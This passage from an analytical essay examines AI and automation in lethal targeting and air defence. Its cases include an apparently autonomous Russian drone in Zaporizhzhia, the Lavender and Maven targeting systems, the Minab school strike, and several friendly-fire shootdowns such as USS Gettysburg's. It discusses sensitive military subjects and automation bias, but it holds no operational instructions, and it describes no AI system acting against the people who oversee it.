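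Light covers three kilometres in 10 microseconds, while a missile averaging 700 metres per second takes a little over four seconds. A laser therefore saves about four seconds, minus the few it needs to burn through the target. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 150 seconds to cover the same distance. If the soldiers in Texas had anything like that long, saving four seconds made no difference. They needed to know that the border agency was flying there, and a laser does not shorten the telephone call needed to find out.

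The few seconds saved let the crew wait a little longer before firing, and they can switch off the beam if they change their minds in the first second or two. But the extra time helps only if the crew uses it to ask somebody.

The FAA responded by closing more of the airspace, for four months according to The War Zone. This reduces the number of aircraft a crew might hit by mistake, though it would not have protected a government drone flying there on official business. The military has kept using the lasers, and disabled three drones with one along the border later that year. Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026) reports that the February shootdown led to calls for better coordination between the agencies.

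### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that no person was guiding it. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and find its own target there, probably the propane tanks.

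Several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one was not transmitting. They carried Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs of two other drones.

None of this proves that a drone chose what to hit. A drone that steers by comparing the ground with stored pictures would also have a camera and a computer, and could still be heading for fixed coordinates. The best evidence is the code, which was not encrypted and, according to Ukrainian officials, showed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, but outsiders have not been able to check this. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the one that killed Bubynets. The conclusion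 that the drone chose its target is probably right, though it comes from one side in a war.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Drones of this kind may have killed soldiers earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut about two years before, in which ten drones were set to destroy whatever they found and killed two Russian soldiers.

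The Zaporizhzhia drone hit a wall on its way to a civilian petrol station, so the immediate failure was one of navigation, not of mistaking a civilian for a soldier. People had sent it to the station, where it would have blown up propane tanks if everything had worked, so a better classifier would have made the attack worse.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Most targets on the ground, such as petrol stations, do not attack anyone, so speed here means how many targets an army approves in a day.

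In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data, such as their telephone use and contacts, resembled those of known militants. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred, judged about 90% of the marks correct, and then let soldiers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

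That check would catch a phone a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. If 10% of the 37,000 were misidentified, 3,700 people on the list were not militants even by the army's own definition. The officers also said that the definition was sometimes loose, and that police and civil defence workers could resemble militants in the data.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers who gave a different account were anonymous, so outsiders cannot be certain which account is right, but the officers' descriptions of the procedure, based on their own work, agreed with each other.

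Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. An hour each would take 37,000 hours, or 23 eight-hour days for 200 analysts. An army fighting a long war could have managed that. It would have struck fewer people in the first weeks, and some real militants might have escaped or attacked in the meantime, but no incoming missile forced the officer to decide in 20 seconds.

### Maven in the Iran war

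Maven began in 2017 as a project to find vehicles and people in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the AI marks objects of interest and human analysts remain responsible for checking its labels. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) states that the software can automate every step between a person's approval of a target and the weapon.

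An officer of the 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The change could be a pure gain if he had been spending the saved time copying coordinates between programs, but a loss if he had been spending some of it looking at the target.

Maven can find things that people miss. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released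 a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but a person misidentified the people in it.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Pentagon used Maven to pick out the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

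### The school in Minab

On the first morning, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of the base.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but Bloomberg described the findings in September, citing officials who had taken part. The fullest summary is in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter strongly hostile to the Trump administration. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a short summary in the Russian press, gives the same main causes: outdated intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in AI.

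The error began in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, which still listed the building as part of the base. But walls and separate entrances had cut it off by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a playground and a football pitch. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database.

Human decisions made the error less likely to be caught. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten such staff to one, and nobody from a civilian-harm team looked at the Minab site. CNN's sources, in a report carried by the Californian television station KEYT, said that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and had done so for "expediency".

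The role of AI in the strike is the hardest part to establish. In March, former officials told Semafor that people were to blame, and Semafor chose the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, agreed that the missiles had almost certainly flown to coordinates someone had given them, though he told Military Times that he had no inside knowledge. Nothing published so far shows that an AI program classified the school as a military building.

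Bloomberg's later account is consistent with this. It reported that Maven had cut the work of preparing and checking targets from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in them, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The staff who expected warnings were relying on a check that did not exist, a form of automation bias in which people take the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence is sound. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target.

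That function might have saved the school, since computers are good at the tedious work of comparing a record's date with recent satellite images. But if CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. In that case, more automation would have helped only if it had been harder to override.

The speed of weapons had little to do with the strike on the school. The building had stood behind its own wall for about nine years. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine wrote of "preselected lists of targets", so staff had chosen at least some of the targets before the attack began (Kaine (2026)). There are good military reasons to hit mobile missile launchers in the first hours, before they can drive away. But buildings don't move, so commanders could have attacked the launchers at once and left the buildings with old records until somebody had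 looked at a new picture.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk was that nobody checked the results afterwards. Without such checks, the campaign's overall error rate is unknown. If 1% of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month were wrong, there were 130 mistakes, and most would have been much harder to notice than a strike on a school full of children.

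By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Delaying the strikes on the doubtful buildings by a week would probably have done the United States very little harm.

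## Shootdowns of friendly aircraft over the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and December 2026 the United States lost five fighter jets to friendly fire: one over the Red Sea, three over Kuwait and one near the Strait of Hormuz. All nine people aboard ejected and survived. The Red Sea shootdown is by far the best documented in public, because the US Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation of it in December 2025.

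### The night of 21 December 2024

USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships there for over a year. *Gettysburg* was the first ship to come out of a controversial modernisation programme that had lasted years, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025).

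On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's jets bombed Houthi targets for the first time, and the Houthis struck back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. An American official said the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of the group's defensive missiles, but officers on the carrier controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a study of the Navy report, Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026) calls this split a small but crucial disconnect. *Gettysburg*'s crew had only a couple of printed slides from the raid briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which they would leave a target to the ships.

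The table combines Shukla's timeline with that of Air Force Times. The times are GMT, three hours behind local time.

| GMT | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | *Gettysburg*'s crew report that they have lost Link 16, the data link that connects them to the jets |
| 18:17 | The strike jets take off |
| 20:03 | The jets report that they have dropped their weapons. A radar aircraft tracks eight more threats, and commanders send some of the jets to help defend the ships |
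| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 21:51 | The last strike jets have landed, but some defending fighters and tankers are still in the air |
| 23:23 | *Gettysburg* detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 to 23:25 | *Gettysburg* fires at the first |
| About 40 seconds later | *Gettysburg* fires at the second |

Both tracks were F/A-18 jets coming back to land. The first had been working as a tanker and had recently refuelled the second.

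Several things went wrong at about the same time. A new shift was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew had switched off part of the ship's radar to avoid harming a helicopter that was landing on the deck, and they restored full coverage only shortly before they fired. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was also failing. In the week before, the crew had logged an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5, its encrypted signal. In the last five hours, Mode 5 failed five times, about twice the week's hourly rate, and each time the crew restarted the equipment without telling the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new shift did not know about the fault.

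The first jet was flying at about 550 kilometres per hour, had descended to 600 metres and was in contact with the carrier's landing controllers. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. It turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew, about nine kilometres behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. They accelerated, and the second missile's motor burned out before the missile passed about 30 metres from them. *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

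### How "unknown" became "hostile"

*Gettysburg*'s screens labelled the jets "unknown", which meant only that the system lacked evidence either way. The crew judged them hostile partly by elimination. They believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, perhaps because the strike jets had done so by 21:51, so they had no harmless explanation for two objects flying towards the ships. They also believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so the lack of a friendly label seemed to be evidence that the objects were not friendly.

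The group was under attack, so an unidentified track was more dangerous. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that in such conditions the escorts are supposed to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a broken IFF set can be enough to make a friendly aircraft a target.

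A simple calculation shows how the two false beliefs reinforced each other. The figures are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. Suppose a working IFF set fails to get an answer from a friendly jet one time in 100, and missiles never answer. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. If the set is out of order a fifth of the time, friendly jets are silent about 21% of the time, and silence is only about five times as likely from a missile as from a jet. Suppose also that a crew who think their jets have landed start with odds of 20 to 1 that a track is a missile, while a crew who know that jets are still coming back start with odds of 4 to 1 that it is a jet.

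| What the crew know | Probability of a missile, after silence |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 99.95% |
| The IFF set is unreliable | 99% |
| Jets are still coming back | 96% |
| Both facts | 55% |

If only one of the mistakes were corrected, the crew would still be nearly certain that they faced a missile. They may also have taken the second track as confirmation of the first, since two objects in a line look like a salvo, but the same faults could have hidden the identity of both.

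Even a 55% probability would justify firing under the earlier break-even formula, which gave a threshold of about 5% for a jet with a crew of two. But the formula compares only firing and not firing, and the crew deciding whether to fire could also have asked the carrier if it was expecting any jets. If the answer took ten seconds, asking would have led to deaths only if a real missile got through because of the delay.

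The jets' speed and height were also evidence that they were not missiles, since anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly faster and much closer to the water than these jets were flying. The Navy's investigators mentioned "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. The public accounts do not give the speeds and heights the operators saw, so it is unclear whether they misread this evidence or never looked at it.

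The three-hour loss of Link 16 probably mattered less than it seems to. Commanders gave the strike jets a new job during the outage, but Hodges knew about the change. He told investigators that it surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it. The link had also been back for more than two hours when he fired. A more direct problem was that the cruiser had trouble with the messages that aircraft send over the link to report their own position and identity.

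### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group used "command by negation", meaning Hodges could act on his own judgment unless the admiral on the carrier, or the admiral's watch officer, overruled him. They supervised the captain much as an operator supervises a weapon in automatic mode.

*Gettysburg* announced over the radio that it was engaging a track. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the watch officer still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

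TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but that she was not forceful enough to get through the noise.

The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The admiral had about 40 seconds between the launches, which was enough time to order the ship to cease fire but not much time to discover that a cruiser with one of the world's best radars had made a mistake. Most of the five minutes came after both missiles had left the ship, when an order would mainly have protected the third jet.

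If the admiral's staff had known about the IFF faults in the hours before the shootdown, they could have told *Gettysburg* to check with the carrier before firing at anything near the landing route. Command by negation requires the supervisor to know when a subordinate's equipment is unreliable, and nobody had told the carrier about the faults.

### Training, software and blame

The investigators thought people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that he had been "constrained by a series of previous actions/decisions", some of them outside his control. He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Fatigue may have contributed, according to Business Insider.

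The cruiser and the carrier had hardly practised together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. *Gettysburg* operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One of the group's officials told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

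Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and lack of practice. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not said how it disciplined anyone.

The published accounts disagree about the equipment's role. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, blames training, teamwork and a lack of "forceful backup" (people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough). It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed. But the conclusion TWZ quotes from the full report lists the condition of the IFF and data links among the circumstances that made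 the decision to fire wrong.

The Navy's spending also suggests the faults were serious. Officials told reporters that the Navy had put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. They said the IFF problem was in software and affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

If the problem was that widespread, it cannot be the whole explanation. More than 30 American warships fought in the Red Sea campaign, many presumably with the same fault, but only *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down a friendly jet. The others may have had fewer failures, or fewer jets landing nearby during an attack. Still, the difference suggests that what the crew believed and did that night mattered a great deal.

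Asking another Aegis ship to confirm the track might not have helped, since it could have had the same fault, like the two Patriot batteries in 2003. The carrier's landing controllers would have been a better check, because they were talking to the pilots.

### Would Aegis have held fire?

Aegis already had an automatic safeguard against this mistake. Eyer explains that the system interrogates a target before any missile launch and, if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply, blocks the crew from firing, even on the captain's order. The safeguard could have saved both jets only if the system had received their replies.

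Eyer blames the ship's software, which he says was delaying three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, the aircraft's own position reports from Link 16, and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar signals. He writes that one operator got a valid reply from the first jet. The crew then switched off part of the radar for the helicopter and lost the track, and when the jet reappeared someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet's radar and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer, and a spoken report might have stopped the shot.

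Eyer relied on unnamed sources and published his account months before the Navy released its report. The Navy's later admission of a fleet-wide IFF fault supports his main point. The stories about the two operators remain unconfirmed. Eyer also reports that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but Shukla writes that the defending aircraft took off with working links.

As with *Vincennes*, a fully automatic ship's response would have depended on its instructions. If it had been programmed to fire at every unidentified object that approached, it would have fired at both jets sooner than the crew did, and probably at the third as well. If the rule had also required the object to be flying at a missile's speed and height, the ship would probably not have fired at any of the three, provided that its radar data were accurate.

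The problem is harder when the radar loses the track. A jet flying at 150 metres per second that disappears from radar for five minutes could be anywhere within 45 kilometres of its last position, so a computer could not reliably tell whether a new track was the same aircraft. But it could keep a record that a friendly jet had been in the area and had not landed. With a running count of the aircraft that had taken off and come back, it could warn the crew when they acted as if no friendly aircraft were still in the air, and it would not need any authority to fire to do this.

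The broken IFF equipment no longer labelled the jets as friendly, and the crew misidentified them and fired quickly. People decided to fire both missiles. More automation could have helped by checking the crew's identification, but an automatic trigger relying on the same faulty IFF would have been at least as dangerous.

### The German frigate that missed

Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The *Hessen* had just joined the European Union's mission to protect merchant shipping.

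German officials said at the time that *Hessen*'s crew had first asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, and nobody had claimed it. According to German press reports, the drone was flying on a separate American mission and was not sending an identification signal. If so, *Hessen*'s crew made the check that *Gettysburg*'s crew should have made ten months later, but it did not help because the people they asked did not know whose drone it was.

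Haste is an unlikely explanation. A Reaper cruises at roughly 80 metres per second, so it takes about two minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and the crew had time to ask whose drone it was. An automatic system would have received no IFF reply either and would probably have fired too, unless its rules barred it from firing at aircraft that flew like a Reaper. The useful remedy was for the Americans to tell the Germans where the drone was flying.

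The shot was also easier to defend than *Gettysburg*'s, since the drone had no crew, although it cost about $30 million.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 07:00 local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. "Air defenses" could mean ground-based missile batteries or fighters.

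Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the incident soon believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, and that a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory. A former Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. Video appears to show one of the jets spinning down without its tail fins.

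Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, a September report in the Brazilian aviation press, that experts who had studied images thought an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. The causes of the misidentification were still not fully public. Central Command does not appear to have released a final finding by early December.

Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* gives a different account, in which Kuwaiti air-defence operators with a cluttered radar picture mistook the three jets for Iranian attackers. In the version published by Defense.info, Laird argues that IBCS, an American system that connects radars and missile launchers into one network, would probably have prevented the incident. This is plausible if a ground battery fired, but if a fighter pilot fired, a better radar picture on the ground would have helped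 only if somebody had passed it to the pilot in time.

The former pilot said that pilots who get no friendly IFF reply are supposed to identify the other aircraft by sight. He found it hard to believe that anyone would mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft.

It may be easier than he suggests. From three kilometres behind, an F-15E's 13-metre wingspan looks about half as wide as the full moon, and Iran's F-14s and MiG-29s also have two engines and two tail fins. The Kuwaitis also had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. But the incident happened in daylight, and a pilot behind an aircraft that was not manoeuvring aggressively could probably have taken a closer look. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, haste was probably part of the explanation.

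A single identification error may have caused the loss of all three jets. A pilot who had decided that one aircraft was Iranian might have assumed the same about the others flying with it, an error that American doctrine warns about and calls "guilt by association". Valduga cites Congressional Research Service figures showing that friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign. Because all three were lost in one incident, that 75% share is weak evidence of the risk on other days. An Iranian missile brought down the fourth F-15E in April. Its pilot was one of those who had ejected over Kuwait a month earlier, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

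Whether an automatic system would have held fire depends mostly on the transponders. If the F-15Es were sending valid replies and the Kuwaiti jet could read them, a lock like the one on Aegis would have blocked the shots. Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If it was off, or if the Kuwaiti equipment could not read the codes, the computer would have had no reply to act on, but the pilot could still have tried to identify the aircraft by sight.

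### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot was in good condition, and several news outlets reported that an uncrewed boat had rescued the pilot. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces in the area.

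CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the incident as confirmed friendly fire, which fairly summarizes the assessment. But it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. The pilot may have ejected before a missile arrived, as the first crew did over the Red Sea.

"Incorrect targeting" could also describe two different mistakes. Someone may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian drone and fired at it. Or someone may have fired at a real drone, and the missile may then have turned towards the F-16, as the Syrian missile may have done when it hit the Russian Il-20 in 2018. In the first case, a working IFF check before launch might have prevented the loss. In the second, the target was a real enemy, so even with a more careful pilot or an automatic identification system, there would have been no reason to hold fire without a check for friendly aircraft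 near the missile's path.

Central Command has not said what kind of aircraft was responsible, whether it had a crew, or whether the two aircraft's IFF and data links were working. Until investigators publish those details, the case supports neither side of the argument about delegation.
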